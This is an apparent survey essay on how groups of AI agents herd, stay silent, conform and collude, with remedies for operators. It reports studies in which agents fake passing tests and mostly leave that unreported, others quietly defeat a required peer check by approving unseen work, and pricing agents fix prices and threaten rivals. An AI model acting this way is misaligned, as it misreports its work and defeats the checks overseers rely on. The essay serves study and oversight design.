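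The remedies tested are the best evidence that the number of responsible agents matters. Telling every coder that it was personally responsible for the safety of the whole system and should fix any problem in any module did not close the gap. Neither did having agents review one another's work, even with instructions to look for safety problems. Giving one coder that responsibility and the power to change any file worked for three of the five models, and it worked reliably for all five when the manager also wrote a safety specification for the team. When all the coders were responsible, each had much the same authority as the single lead, so authority alone can't explain the difference. But every team had nine agents with narrow assignments, so the experiment doesn't show how much each additional onlooker lowers the chance that an agent acts.

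*Worse Together* (2026) found a similar pattern among personal assistants acting for different users in scenarios such as a joint food order. Teams without a leader kept to what the users had asked for in 44% of episodes with Claude Opus 5 and 37% with Claude Sonnet 5. Giving every agent written house rules raised these rates to 58% and 61%, while using a single coordinator raised them to 88% and 75%. Conflicting wishes among the users may explain some of the failures.

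Other studies that use the term "bystander effect" measure something else or are too small to settle the matter. In *The Bystander Effect in Multi-Agent Reasoning*, Shehata and Li (2026) told models that other models would audit their answers. One auditor with no stated opinion changed accuracy by at most 0.04 in eight of nine combinations of model and dataset. In the ninth, GPT-5.4's accuracy fell from 0.98 to 0.25. The other sharp falls came only when the prompt claimed that two or more auditors had already agreed on a wrong answer. On another dataset, this claim lowered GPT-5.4's accuracy from 1.00 to 0.23, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 never adopted the auditors' answer on any dataset. Those falls show conformity to a majority, not reluctance to act in front of others. Only the ninth case could reflect an auditor's presence alone, and the study did not test several auditors who expressed no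 view.

In *They'll Verify. They Just Won't Act* (2026), an automated checker blocked unsafe code changes 41% of the time when it worked alone and 30% of the time when it was part of a chain. With about 60 runs of each, that difference could easily be due to chance. *Simulating Human Behavior with the Psychological-mechanism Agent* (2025) found less helping in larger groups, but its agents were built to imitate people, so the result is weak evidence of how agents behave at work.

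No published experiment appears to vary only the number of working agents that can see the same problem. *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (2026), a benchmark of classic psychological effects, lists a bystander test in a shared channel among its planned experiments. Such a test would have to measure both how often each agent reports the problem and how often at least one does, because in people the first rate can fall while the second does not. It would also have to avoid famous scenarios, because in the same benchmark some effects appeared only when the prompt named the original experiment.

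### Decisive facts and vague doubts

An agent can also hold back because what it knows contradicts what everyone else believes. Suppose 99 of the firm's agents have seen only that the script ran smoothly on a copy, and one has read the faulty command. Psychologists call this a hidden profile, a problem in which the facts everyone shares point to the wrong choice and the decisive facts are scattered among individual members.

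Anthropic tested groups of four agents on hidden profiles, tasks in which the facts that all members share favour the worse of two options, such as two job candidates. The agents discussed the options and then voted, in 400 episodes per model. Groups of Mythos 5 agents chose the better option about 85% of the time, while groups of the other models did so only 17% to 36% of the time. A single agent with all the facts was nearly always right, so the groups failed because they didn't pool what they knew. The other models' groups did worse than chance, as one would expect if the shared facts steered the discussion.

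A group can fail even when one agent has the decisive fact. That agent may never mention it, may mention it and then defer to the others, or may not be believed. Success rates alone can't distinguish these causes. Making agents more willing to believe a lone dissenter would help when the agent isn't believed, but Anthropic points out that it would also make them easier to mislead, as when agents relied on a scout that lied to them.

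In *From Process Loss to Assembly Bonus*, Tak, Misu and colleagues (2026) compared 500 groups of people with thousands of groups of three agents that ran on small open-weight models. Group members first worked alone on a logic puzzle about which cards to turn over to test a rule, then discussed it in a chat. When only one member had picked a particular card, people almost always brought it up early, whereas agents often never mentioned it. Agents also moved toward the majority more strongly than people did and settled sooner. When agents could bid for a turn to speak, those with wrong answers bid higher than those with right ones.

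The agents' results were no worse than people's, however. When only one member started with the right answer, the group's average final score fell below that member's in 46% to 51% of the agents' runs. For people the figure was 53% to 79%, though only 96 human groups started that way. Even when all the agents started out right, they often talked one another out of it, and the final average fell below the starting score in 35% of those runs. Tak and colleagues tried showing everyone's first answers at the start and adding a confidence score based on how good each agent's current answer really was. Both helped only modestly, so a lack of information about who is right doesn't fully explain the problem.

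An agent's hedged wording can make later agents more cautious, even when the data are the same. Bajaj, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Safety and Fairness in Agentic AI Depend on Interaction Topology*, passed invented credit applications through a chain of four agents with different roles, the last of which made the decision. When an earlier agent called a risk "slightly elevated but acceptable", later agents acting as risk managers tended to read this as a warning. Denials rose by 23% compared with neutral wording of the same data. In the firm's log, a note that the script is "probably fine" might likewise stop the next agent from running it, even if it is safe.

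Bajaj and colleagues also report that agents on models with at least 70 billion parameters agreed more than 99.9% of the time and corrected fewer than 0.1% of errors. Agents on small models agreed about 90% of the time and corrected about 20% of errors. Agreement is weak evidence of copying, because the four agents ran on one model and read the same application. Stronger evidence is that approvals were lowest when the risk manager went first, although the first agent had no say in the final decision. The models, from the Llama 3, Qwen2.5 and Mistral families, are now old, and Mythos 5's results on hidden profiles suggest that stronger models may resist a false consensus better.

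### Refusing without reporting

Agents in a fleet may all refuse to do something harmful but tell no one about it. Zarov and colleagues tested this in three scenarios, in which agents could take control away from a human committee, sign a doctored safety report, or join a cyberattack at other agents' urging. None of 2,400 agents took control, none joined the attack, and at least 99% refused to sign at every stage of training.

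Reporting was much less stable. Early in training, at least one agent raised a concern with an independent inspector in every run of the first scenario. From the next test onward, that happened in at most 7% of runs. In the cyberattack scenario, reports to the humans in charge fell from 77% of runs to none. The share of engineers who reported the doctored document fell from 68% to under 40%, then recovered to 68% and ended at 53%. Agents still recognised the problems, and for most of training some agent considered alerting the humans in nearly every cyberattack run. Zarov and colleagues suggest that reporting may have declined because training did not reward it, but their experiments do not isolate the cause. They also did not test agents alone, so the decline may be unrelated to the presence of other agents.

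Malenfant (2026), in *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models*, shows that rewards can affect whether an agent acts even when no other agent could act in its place. An agent could do its own task for a small reward or give up some reward to uncover a danger in another agent's case. Malenfant varied the agent's share of the team's reward, but looking for the danger always benefited the pair. GPT-5.6 Sol never looked when doing so would leave it slightly worse off, and always looked when it would end up slightly better off. Claude Fable 5 looked in 98% of the cases where doing so was against its own interest. Both models understood the payoffs perfectly. An operator that assigns one agent to watch for faults may therefore still receive no reports if the instructions reward that agent only for its own work.

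### Reporting a peer, and whether refusal spreads

Reporting a fellow agent's misconduct is a harder case. In *Do Machines Learn Deviance From Their Peers?*, Ozer, Akgul and Chakravorty (2026) formed 420 teams of three agents and a scripted fourth member. Each agent had its own coding task, which it could not finish honestly because one test contradicted the instructions. In a third of the teams, the scripted member announced in the team chat that it had cheated.

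Claude Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5 agents told the user about the cheating in 87% to 97% of their final reports. The other five models did so in 20% of reports or fewer. GPT-5.6 Sol's agents never opened the message, so their silence is uninformative, but agents running the other four models usually opened it. Telling the agents that a human auditor would read the chat made little difference, raising the share of reports that mentioned the cheating from 29% to 31%.

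Almost nobody objected in the chat. Of the 420 agents in these teams, 332 read the admission, but agents in only nine of the 140 teams posted anything. Two Claude Opus agents urged the cheater to tell its user. The instructions told agents not to discuss their tasks, which may explain some of the silence. An agent judging its colleagues by the chat would have thought that hardly anyone minded, although most of the Claude agents were about to report the cheating.

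This experiment does not test the bystander effect either, because the number of onlookers was always three. Reporting also took only one sentence in a report that the agent had to write anyway, so under the volunteer's dilemma, an agent had little reason to leave the job to others. The low reporting rates among the other models therefore suggest that they didn't see the cheating as something to report.

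Willing agents can work around one that refuses, as they did in Shen and colleagues' teams, so it matters whether refusals spread. If a team's agents always refuse together, the team turns down as many jobs as one agent would. On a legitimate task, the same correlation would be harmful because one mistaken refusal would stop every agent, much as a high threshold can leave all 100 agents declining to run a safe script.

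Zarov and colleagues' agents refused almost unanimously, but copies of one model may refuse alike without influencing one another. Ozer and colleagues' experiment comes closer to testing for influence. In another third of the teams, the scripted member announced that it had left the faulty test failing and explained why in its report. In these teams, 56% of agents cheated, compared with 63% when the scripted member said nothing. For DeepSeek V4 Pro, the share fell from 78% to 45%, whereas it rose to 98% when the scripted member announced that it had cheated. The two Claude models never cheated in any version, and GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.6 Flash nearly always did, so the honest example reduced cheating only in models that cheated some of the time. It did not reduce cheating in 60 teams that mixed models from different companies.

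The scripted member that set an honest example did its task and declined only to fake the result, so it did not refuse the task itself. No published experiment appears to test whether one agent's refusal of a task leads others to refuse it, or whether giving a reason makes a refusal more influential.

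## When agents agree, openly or tacitly

Herding agents and colluding agents can leave identical logs, because the difference lies in why each agent keeps to the common choice. A herding agent follows what others have done, but the others would have no reason to punish it if it didn't. Colluding agents keep to a joint course of action because each expects the others to do so and would lose by being the only one to deviate. In a price cartel, the standard example, each seller charges a high price only as long as the others do, and a seller that undercuts them can expect them to cut their prices too.

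### Miscoordination, conflict and collusion

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) lists collusion as one of three ways groups of agents fail. The first is miscoordination, in which agents with the same goal fail to act together. Hammond and colleagues trained one driving agent on American conventions for giving way to emergency vehicles and another on Indian ones. The pair failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with 2 of 40 for agents without this training. The second is conflict, in which agents with different goals fail to cooperate when cooperation would benefit them. The third, collusion, is unwelcome cooperation, such as between sellers who ought to compete.

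A single operator can cause conflict by accident. Anthropic told three agents to translate the same program into three different programming languages, without telling them about one another. They soon began sabotaging one another's work, whichever model they ran on. Agents on Mythos 5 reached a truce in 98% of 120 runs, but most runs with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or without a settlement.

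Training that prevents one of these failures can encourage another, as Anderson points out. Agents that learn to serve a lead agent may defer too readily to any group, while those that learn to resist exploitation may become aggressive. In Vending Bench Arena, a simulation in which agents run competing businesses, Claude models formed illegal cartels and threatened rivals. Anthropic attributed this to training on business tasks and on resisting hostile agents. The behaviour disappeared when Anthropic left that training out of Opus 4.8.

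Economists call collusion explicit if the parties communicate and tacit if they do not. Hammond and colleagues doubt that the distinction suits AI agents, whose choices may match because of a common cause as well as communication. They also argue that agents need not be rivals to collude. Agents with the same goal can cooperate toward something their operator does not want, as OpenAI's agents did on their message board.

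### When a high price can last

Suppose n sellers offer identical goods at equal cost, and every buyer goes to the cheapest. If all of them charge the price a monopolist would choose, they share a profit of M in each round, or M/n each. A seller that undercuts the others by a penny takes nearly all of M for one round. In the trigger strategy that *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence* (2026) traces to the economist James Friedman, the sellers cooperate until someone defects and then compete forever, which with identical goods means selling at cost and making no profit.

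The discount factor δ, between 0 and 1, is what a unit of profit in the next round is worth now. Keeping the high price is worth

M/n × (1 + δ + δ² + …) = M / [n(1−δ)],

while undercutting is worth M. The high price can therefore last only if M / [n(1−δ)] is at least M, which gives

δ ≥ (n−1)/n.

To sustain collusion, three sellers need a discount factor δ of at least 0.67, and eight need 0.875. More sellers make collusion harder because each one's share of the profit at the high price shrinks, while the profit from undercutting stays the same. If δ is the chance that there will be another round, n sellers must expect the game to last at least n rounds.

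The threat to sell at cost is credible because, once everyone else does so, no seller gains by raising its own price. But it fails if the sellers know which round is the last. Nobody can punish a price cut in that round, so everyone cuts. Since prices will fall in the last round anyway, the threat can't deter a cut in the round before, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round.

The same condition holds for any price between cost and the monopoly price, so sellers that meet it must still settle on a price. Private messages help them do this, and public prices help them see who has undercut the agreed price.

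The comparison also works outside markets. If an agent earns C per round by following the joint plan, D in the round when it deviates and P per round afterwards, with D greater than P, it should keep to the plan if δ ≥ (D−C)/(D−P).

### Pricing agents

*Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024) showed that two GPT-4 agents could reach high prices without exchanging any messages. In each of 300 rounds, the agents set prices for competing firms after seeing both firms' earlier prices. They were instructed to maximise long-run profit, with no mention of cooperating. The study used two versions of the instructions, and prices rose above the competitive level under both. Prices were higher, and profits close to a monopolist's, when the instructions warned against undermining profitability than when they pointed out that lower prices usually sell more.

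Concern about price wars was part of the cause of the high prices. When Fish and colleagues restarted the market at earlier points and replaced an agent's notes with a sentence about avoiding price wars, the agent's price rose by about 5% of the monopoly markup. A sentence in favour of undercutting lowered the price by about as much. An August 2026 version of the paper reports that the high prices also appear with GPT-5.2.

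Anthropic has since run a pricing game with three to eight agents that paid the same wholesale price and each tried to maximise its own profit. When the agents had a private channel, one warned in the first round that a price war "just burns everyone's margin", and by the third round they had explicitly agreed on minimum prices. When Anthropic removed every direct channel, the agents matched one another's prices to the penny through a public board of listings.

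The agreed price floors are clear evidence of collusion. The matching prices are weaker evidence because competing sellers with equal costs should also end up at the same price. Copies of one model may also make the same choice without expecting anything of one another, as when they all defected at once in Anthropic's prisoner's dilemma. Anthropic did not publish the price levels from runs without the channel or force an agent to undercut the others.

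In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026) varied the number of sellers and their patience. Their agents ran on DeepSeek-R1 and, as in the experiment by Fish and colleagues, could not send messages. The table shows their results alongside the thresholds for identical goods.

| Sellers | Lowest discount factor that sustains a high price | Price above the competitive level, Keppo and colleagues |
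|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.50 | 22% |
| 3 | 0.67 | 36% |
| 4 | 0.75 | 11% |
| 5 | 0.80 | 3% |

Only the direction is comparable, because the model does not assume that all buyers go to the cheapest seller. The increase from two sellers to three does not fit the simple theory, although three sellers took longer to settle. The competitive price usually falls as sellers join, so the same high price would count as a larger rise above it.

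Some differences between sellers also weakened collusion. Two patient agents priced 22% above the competitive level, but a patient agent paired with one that cared only about immediate profit reached 10%. When one seller had less access to its rival's past prices, prices were 7% above the competitive level. Pairing a larger model with a smaller one had almost no effect, at 21%, because the larger model led and the smaller one followed. A firm that buys a cheaper, smaller model for some of its agents therefore can't rely on the size difference to prevent collusion.

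### Whether anyone punishes a price cut

High prices alone do not show that sellers are enforcing an open or tacit agreement. Fish and colleagues found that sellers tended to lower their prices after a rival did, and considered this consistent with punishment. But a seller that only maximises its current profit will also lower its price somewhat when its rival does.

Tran and Yu (2026), in *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?*, tested directly for punishment. They copied a running market, forced one agent in the copy to cheat by cutting its price for a single round, and compared its rival's behaviour in the two versions. Both versions used the same random numbers as far as possible, so that the forced price cut would be the main difference between them. In this market, a seller that only maximises current profit would respond to a price cut by lowering its own price by 29% to 44% as much. Punishment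 requires a stronger response that also leaves the cheating agent no better off.

Only one of nine pricing agents that ran on models with no special training for the market punished price cuts. That agent, GPT-5.2 in the set-up of Fish and colleagues, matched a 10% cut in full on average, though only two of its eight sessions had reached cartel-like outcomes. Other models' prices depended on the unit of currency, which should not matter to a seller that understands its market. Their high prices came from crude rules of thumb.

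Tran and Yu also trained copies of a small model, Qwen3-0.6B, against two kinds of rival. Copies trained against a rival that always repeated their last price learned to keep prices high. Those trained against a cheating rival learned to match its cuts. When each kind played against itself, both earned nearly the full cartel profit, so an observer who saw only prices and profits could not have told them apart. But the first kind ignored a forced price cut, which made cheating profitable, while the second kind matched it in full. Only four of the nine training runs with a cheating rival produced agents that enforced the high price.

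Economists disagree about whether this difference matters, and *Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition* (2024) sets out both positions. Joseph Harrington defines collusion as the use of strategies that reward firms for keeping to a high price and punish them for departing from it. Abada and colleagues reply that high prices harm consumers whatever causes them. They are right about the harm, but a regulator also needs to know the cause to choose a remedy, because breaking up a cartel will not help if each seller has misjudged its market.

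A test for punishment can also miss high prices that last without it. In *Artificial Intelligence and Spontaneous Collusion* (2022), simpler learning algorithms reach such prices because the way they learn links their choices. Cho and Williams get the same outcome in *Collusive Outcomes Without Collusion* (2024), using a model that rules out every channel for collusion.

### Agents that check one another

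A single operator has little reason to worry about its agents fixing prices with one another, but it may rely on them to check one another's work. Suppose the firm runs the script on a part of its records only if two agents' checks both read "safe". If each check misses a harmful script 30% of the time and the errors are independent, both miss it 9% of the time. If the second agent approves without checking, a harmful script passes 30% of the time, although the log still shows two approvals.

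Shi, Zhang and Yang tested whether agents come to give such approvals in *Emergent Collusion in Long-Horizon LLM Agent Interaction*, a September 2026 paper. According to the Polish newspaper Rzeczpospolita, pairs of agents worked through sequences of ten tasks, such as testing code or querying a database. After each task, they judged whether the partner's answer was right. The rules allowed an agent to accept the partner's work only after checking its complete log, but the logs averaged 5,289 characters and the agents could exchange at most 1,000 per task. The rules therefore required agents to reject every answer, even though they solved 85% to 94% of the tasks correctly and earned a joint reward for each accurate verdict.

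Both agents accepted without the log at least once in 94% of sequences across ten models, and in 66% of all rounds. In 79% of cases the practice became the norm. Rzeczpospolita describes three routes to it, which differed in frequency between models:

| Route | Model most associated with it | Share of that model's cases |
|---|---|---|
| The agents openly agree to accept each other's work | Gemini 3.7 Flash | 90% |
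| One agent accepts and earns the reward, then the other follows | GPT-5.6 Luna | 62.5% |
| Both start accepting without discussing it | Claude Opus 4.6 | 68% |

These routes roughly match agreement, observation and a shared model. But they describe how the practice began, and an agent that followed its partner might soon have accepted on its own, because both had the same incentive.

Luo, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *PROVE*, worked out that incentive using the same game. The pair earns 10 points for each verdict that matches the truth. In their version, an agent's work was right about 87% of the time, so accepting it without evidence earned 8.7 points on average and rejecting it earned 1.3. The pair's average total was then:

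| | Partner accepts | Partner rejects |
|---|---|---|
| Agent accepts | 17.4 | 10 |
| Agent rejects | 10 | 2.6 |

Accepting adds 7.4 points whatever the partner does. In a cartel, a seller that deviates gains now and loses later, so the others need a threat to deter it. Here, an agent that goes back to following the rule loses immediately. In the general condition, the payoff from colluding (C) is 17.4 and the payoff from deviating (D) is 10, so the required discount factor is below zero and the pair needs neither patience nor punishment. The agents are responding to the same incentive more than relying on each other. Their behaviour still counts as collusion for the operator because it defeats the check.

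The reward cannot be the whole explanation, however. Rzeczpospolita reports that when Shi, Zhang and Yang rewarded every acceptance, the rate of joint rule-breaking by Gemini 3.7 Flash fell from 72% to zero. According to the newspaper, the agents broke the rule only when they could justify this as a way to judge the work correctly. The agents' notes to themselves fit this account. Luo and colleagues found in the published records that 98 of 100 Qwen3.6 agents had written a note loosening the rule before they first accepted without the log. The feedback encouraged such notes, because an agent that followed the rule usually learned that its verdict had been wrong.

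### When the reward or the partner changes

In *Sticky Collusion*, Cahyono (2026) used a shorter version of the game to find out what keeps the practice going. He saved each pair's history once both agents had accepted without the log in two episodes. He then changed one thing and resumed the history, using 15 histories for each of three models.

| Condition | GPT-6 Luna | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite |
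|---|---|---|---|
| New pairs that never receive a reward: both accept | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Reward continues: both accept | 83% | 100% | 100% |
| Reward stops, with notice: both accept | 56% | 100% | 97% |
| Reward stops, new partner: remaining agent accepts | 73% | 99% | 56% |
| Reward stops, new partner: newcomer accepts | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Reward stops, both memories wiped: both accept | 0% | 0% | 0% |

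The reward was necessary to start the practice but not to continue it. Pairs that had begun with an open agreement continued the practice in every episode after the notice, though there were only nine such histories. The remaining agents also kept accepting when their partner always refused, so they were not simply keeping an agreement. Cahyono concludes that they had come to believe a summary was enough evidence.

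The partner still had some influence. GPT-6 Luna agents accepted 88% of the time beside their old partner and 73% beside a newcomer. For Gemini agents, the rates were 100% and 56%. With the reward running, joint acceptance returned within five episodes in 13 of 15 Gemini runs that kept one of the original agents, compared with 4 of 15 runs with two new agents. Part of this difference arises because only one agent had to change its behaviour when an original agent remained. But Gemini newcomers also accepted more often beside an experienced agent (49%) than new agents did together (22%), which suggests that they learned from it. For GPT-6 Luna, the same difference (40% against 31%) was not reliable.

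The agents had not agreed to cover for each other's mistakes. When Cahyono lifted the message limit and planted faulty work, agents that had been accepting work without logs approved only 2 of 135 faulty pieces.

### Separating the three sources

Three tests can help an operator or researcher tell collusion from herding and from the effects of a shared model. The table gives the expected result of each test if only one of the three is present.

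| Test | Shared model | Observation | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hide the other agents' choices | Agents still choose alike | Choices return to the independent baseline | The joint course usually fails, because nobody can see who deviates |
| Announce that there will be no later rounds | No change | No change | The joint course fails |
| Force one agent to deviate | Others ignore it | Others may copy it | Others make the deviation costly |

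Hiding agents' choices from one another shows how they behave independently, but it doesn't show whether their earlier choices matched because of observation or agreement. In Anthropic's pricing game, hiding both the public board and the private channel would show how much the matching prices depended on the agents seeing one another. Agents that had already agreed on a price might still keep to it for a while, so the test should start with new agents.

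Changing the incentive can distinguish agreement from observation, but only if the change affects the value of future rewards alone. Changing the immediate reward for a choice would affect every agent's behaviour, whatever had made their choices match. Keppo and colleagues found the pattern expected of agreement when two agents whose instructions concerned only immediate profit priced at about the competitive level. Cahyono's results show why the test also needs new agents, since an established habit can outlast its incentive and look like the effect of a shared model.

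Forcing one agent to deviate is the most direct test for punishment, but copying a price cut can look the same as punishing it. Tran and Yu therefore also measured whether the cut left the agent that made it worse off. Forcing a price rise is a useful second check, because it should not trigger punishment aimed at undercutting. *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence* cites work by Epivent and Lambin in which learning algorithms started price wars after price rises as well as cuts, so their response was not specific to cheating.

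In the firm's fleet, other agents might take a forced refusal as evidence that the script is harmful and decline too. The experimenter could avoid this by giving the refusal an obvious cause unrelated to safety, such as a full disk. Agents that herd should then ignore the refusal, while agents enforcing an agreement might still pressure the one that declined.

Reading what agents write is a poor substitute for these tests. *Colosseum* (2026), a method for auditing collusion in teams of agents, requires evidence of a collusive action because agents may discuss a plan without carrying it out. In Tran and Yu's markets, most of the agents that wrote about price wars never started one.

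Peer review is also difficult to interpret, because an agent may reject work either to follow the rule or to punish another agent. When Cahyono's remaining agents accepted less often alongside a newcomer that always rejected, they may have been returning to the rule or retaliating. Sending complete logs could separate the two explanations, since a retaliating agent would also reject good work it could verify.

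## What the operator can change

An operator can change what each agent sees before it chooses, and whose choice counts. Most of these changes have drawbacks. For example, a change that keeps agents from running a harmful script together may also keep them from running a safe one or acting on a correct warning.

### Blind first rounds

Suppose 11 of the firm's agents record the results of their checks before any agent can see the log or run the script, and all 100 then follow the majority of the 11. If the checks err independently, the majority is wrong about 8% of the time, compared with about 25% when agents choose in turn. On a harmful script, the average number of runs falls from about 25 to about 8. No records are at risk while the 11 results come in, because no agent can run the script yet.

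A blind round can also help when agents act too rarely. If wrongly running the script is nine times as bad as wrongly leaving it alone, agents that choose in turn never run it, even when it is safe. But if at least seven of 11 blind checks read "safe", the script is at least 93% likely to be safe, which is enough to justify running it. A fleet that runs scripts only when they meet this threshold runs 79% of safe scripts and 2% of harmful ones.

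This delays the firm, which has to wait for the slowest of the 11 agents. The delay matters little for a clean-up, but if the agents were trying to contain a fault that was spreading by the minute, waiting would itself be under-action. A blind round removes only the influence of agents observing one another. If the 11 checks all give the same reading on half of the scripts and err independently on the other half, the majority is wrong 19% of the time, and all 100 agents then make the same mistake.

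Reid and colleagues recommend blind voting to organisations whose agents decide by consensus. They also suggest varying the order in which agents contribute, so that groups do not always anchor on the same first speaker. The recorded votes also give the firm a sample of its agents' independent judgements, a baseline that an open log would hide.

### Evidence in place of counts

Once agents can see the log, what it shows affects their behaviour. In a study by Hashemi and colleagues, showing counts made agents deviate from their baseline, and ranking songs by those counts increased the deviation in 12 of 13 models. The operator could remove totals and rankings from the log and show agents' reasons instead.

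Cho and colleagues tested how the presentation of peers' answers affects herding in groups of five copies of GPT-4o mini, using 500 multiple-choice questions about which the model was unsure. Each agent answered, saw the other four answers and answered again. One version combined the features that had most encouraged herding: reasons for each answer, disagreeing answers first, and peers described as having graduate degrees. Another combined features that discouraged it: answers without reasons, agreeing answers first, and peers described as having high-school diplomas.

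| What the agents saw | Changed their answer | All five right | All five gave the same wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing, and answered at once | – | 4% | 9% |
| Nothing, but reasoned step by step | – | 23% | 5% |
| Bare answers, agreement first | 36% | 16% | 53% |
| Random format and order | 55% | 18% | 38% |
| Reasons, disagreement first | 63% | 29% | 25% |

The agents that read reasons changed their answers most often and were also right most often, so more herding does not always mean worse decisions. But they were unanimously wrong five times as often as agents that reasoned alone. An operator that acted whenever the agents were unanimous would have been right 82% of the time with agents that reasoned alone and 54% of the time with agents that read one another's reasons. The versions differed in several ways, so it is unclear from this experiment how much the reasons contributed.

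Reasons can also make a wrong answer more persuasive. Hussain and Nielbo (2026), in *Conformity Mitigations in Large Language Models Lie on a Single Resistance–Receptivity Frontier*, had 23 open-weight models answer questions alone and then told them that their peers disagreed. On a broad test of knowledge, the models gave up 22.8% of their right answers when four peers gave the same wrong answer. This share rose to 24.9% with a one-line rationale and fell to 18.6% when the peers claimed great certainty. It was 15.3% when one peer gave the right answer, although Soffer and colleagues found that a correct ally from the majority's own group made no measurable difference.

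The useful entry for the firm is therefore the result of a check, such as how many needed records the script deleted from a sample, rather than a paragraph on why the script looks safe. Publishing evidence also has drawbacks. Jain and Krishnamurthy (2024), in *Interacting Large Language Model Agents. Interpretable Models and Social Learning*, note that it may contain private data and that long inputs cost more and can lower the quality of a model's answers. Showing each agent only the last few results would shorten the inputs, but they prove that a cascade still forms eventually, because agents know the older evidence only through the actions it led to.

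### Who sees whom

The operator can also limit which agents see one another. In *Conformity Dynamics in LLM Multi-Agent Systems* (Han, Tan and colleagues, 2026), groups of seven agents judged 448 claims that the fact-checking site Snopes had rated true or false. In some groups, each agent saw two to six others and could revise its verdict for up to ten rounds. In the remaining groups, a central agent read the other agents' reports and decided once.

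After each round, a program combined the verdicts. It weighted an agent's own verdict by α times the agent's stated confidence, and each neighbour's verdict by 1−α times that neighbour's confidence. If all the agents are equally confident and α = 0.75, an agent's own vote counts three times as much as a neighbour's. An agent that sees all six others then keeps its verdict unless at least five of them disagree with it.

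Accuracy was usually highest at this setting. For GPT-4o agents that all saw one another, it was 74% at α = 0, 85% at α = 0.75 and 80% at α = 1. This fits a theoretical result by Arieli and colleagues, described in *The Social Learning Barrier* (2025), that agents are less likely to herd on the wrong choice if they slightly underrate others' information.

At α = 0.75, GPT-4o agents that saw only two neighbours were right 79% of the time and took about five rounds to agree, compared with 85% and about three rounds when they saw everyone. But better-connected groups made a larger share of their mistakes with high confidence. The standard errors could be as large as nine percentage points, so small differences between layouts are unreliable. The weight α also did not fully control the agents' influence on one another. At α = 1 the program ignored neighbours, yet groups still reached agreement,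 generally faster than at any other setting, probably because the agents read their neighbours' reports before restating their own verdicts.

Sparse connections protect evidence held by a minority of agents but slow down correct warnings. If the firm's 100 agents formed a ring in which each saw only its two neighbours, a warning would need up to 50 steps to reach everyone. A single-agent measurement like Baumann and Starnini's predicts cascades on any network without further queries to the model, so the firm can compare such layouts without running the whole fleet. It would need a new measurement for each kind of decision.

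### When to let agents follow

The firm will eventually want agents to stop checking and use what the others have found, and it has to decide when. *Steering the Herd* (2025) shows that if each check is right with probability q, an agent's action reveals the result of its check only while the shared belief lies between 1−q and q. For the firm, that range is 30% to 70%. Outside it, agents have to report their results directly.

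Jain and Krishnamurthy work out how long agents should keep reporting. Suppose the firm is watching for a harmful script. Each agent in turn posts the result of its check, and a controller uses Bayes' rule to update the shared belief that the script is harmful. Agents keep posting until this belief exceeds a threshold θ. The controller then announces that the script is harmful, and all later agents act on the announcement without checking.

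The best threshold balances four costs:

- the errors of agents that act on their own reading while evidence is coming in;
- a delay cost for each step in which the script is harmful and the controller has not yet said so;
- a penalty for a false announcement;
- the errors of all the agents that follow a false announcement.

Jain and Krishnamurthy prove that a threshold is the best rule if the costs and readings meet certain conditions, including that a "harmful" reading is more likely when the script is harmful and that the case for announcing grows stronger as the belief rises.

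In the paper's numerical example, readings are right 70% of the time, like the firm's checks. The penalty is 1 for an agent's own error, 10 for each step of delay and 50 for a false announcement, and future penalties are discounted by 1% per step. Starting from even odds, the controller should announce when "harmful" readings lead by two, which brings its belief to 84%. If the penalty for a step of delay were 1 instead of 10, it should wait for a lead of four, or 97%. The firm need not set θ precisely, because each reading moves the belief in a jump, so any threshold between 85% and 92% means waiting for a lead of three.

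The rule tests for only one state, but the firm also loses something by leaving a safe script alone. The firm could instead stop the checks as soon as either reading leads by three. The fleet would then choose wrongly about 7% of the time and need about six checks on average. Doing 11 checks blind gives nearly the same error rate, and although that is more checks, the agents can do them all at once.

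Stopping is also risky because nobody posts a check after the announcement, so a wrong herd lasts as long as an ordinary cascade. Raising the threshold makes wrong herds rarer but prolongs the delay. Jain and Krishnamurthy also suggest using the rule to start with a large, accurate model and switch to a cheaper one once the belief is strong. In their experiments, the language model only turned text into readings and a separate program applied Bayes' rule, so the results do not show that language models left to themselves would follow such a plan.

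### Instructions to stand firm

Cho and colleagues found that changing the prompt, the easiest remedy, had little effect on how often agents changed their answers. On factual questions, 55% of agents changed their answers whether they were told "Please be agreeable", told "Please be stubborn" or given no instruction. On questions of opinion, agents told to be stubborn changed their answers slightly more often than agents given no instruction.

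Reid and colleagues recommend more elaborate prompts, including three that Hussain and Nielbo tested. The tests measured resistance, the share of right answers that a model keeps when its peers unanimously contradict them, and receptivity, the share of wrong answers that it corrects when its peers unanimously give the right one. On the broad knowledge test, models without a special prompt had a resistance of about 75% and a receptivity of about 60%.

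The table shows how each method changed these figures, in percentage points. The last column gives the share of unanimous contradictions that would have to be wrong for the method to break even, ignoring cases where the agent and its peers are both wrong.

| Method | Resistance | Receptivity | Break-even share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Devil's advocate: add a peer with a different wrong answer | +1.5 | −3.7 | 71% |
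| Distillation: condense the context | +5.1 | −5.8 | 53% |
| Empowered persona: give the agent a firmer character | +4.5 | −9.5 | 68% |
| Reflection: ask the agent to reconsider | +7.9 | −15.3 | 66% |
| Anchored reconsideration: change only for a reason it can name | +4.9 | −10.7 | 69% |
| Reasoning: work through the question before answering | +2.6 | +2.2 | Gains on both |

Across the five methods that demanded an immediate answer, receptivity fell almost linearly as resistance rose. Hussain and Nielbo explain that an instruction can change how much weight a model gives its own answer, but the model cannot distinguish a confident peer that is wrong from one that is right. They wrote anchored reconsideration to avoid this trade-off, but it did no better than the rest.

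Whether it is worth making an agent trust its own check more depends on how independent its peers are. If four independent checks all contradict the agent's, the four are wrong only about 7% of the time, so the change would do far more harm than good. It could help if most entries in the log were copies of one early mistake. An agent that trusts its own check is less likely to follow others into running a harmful script, but also less likely to stop when another agent has found the faulty command.

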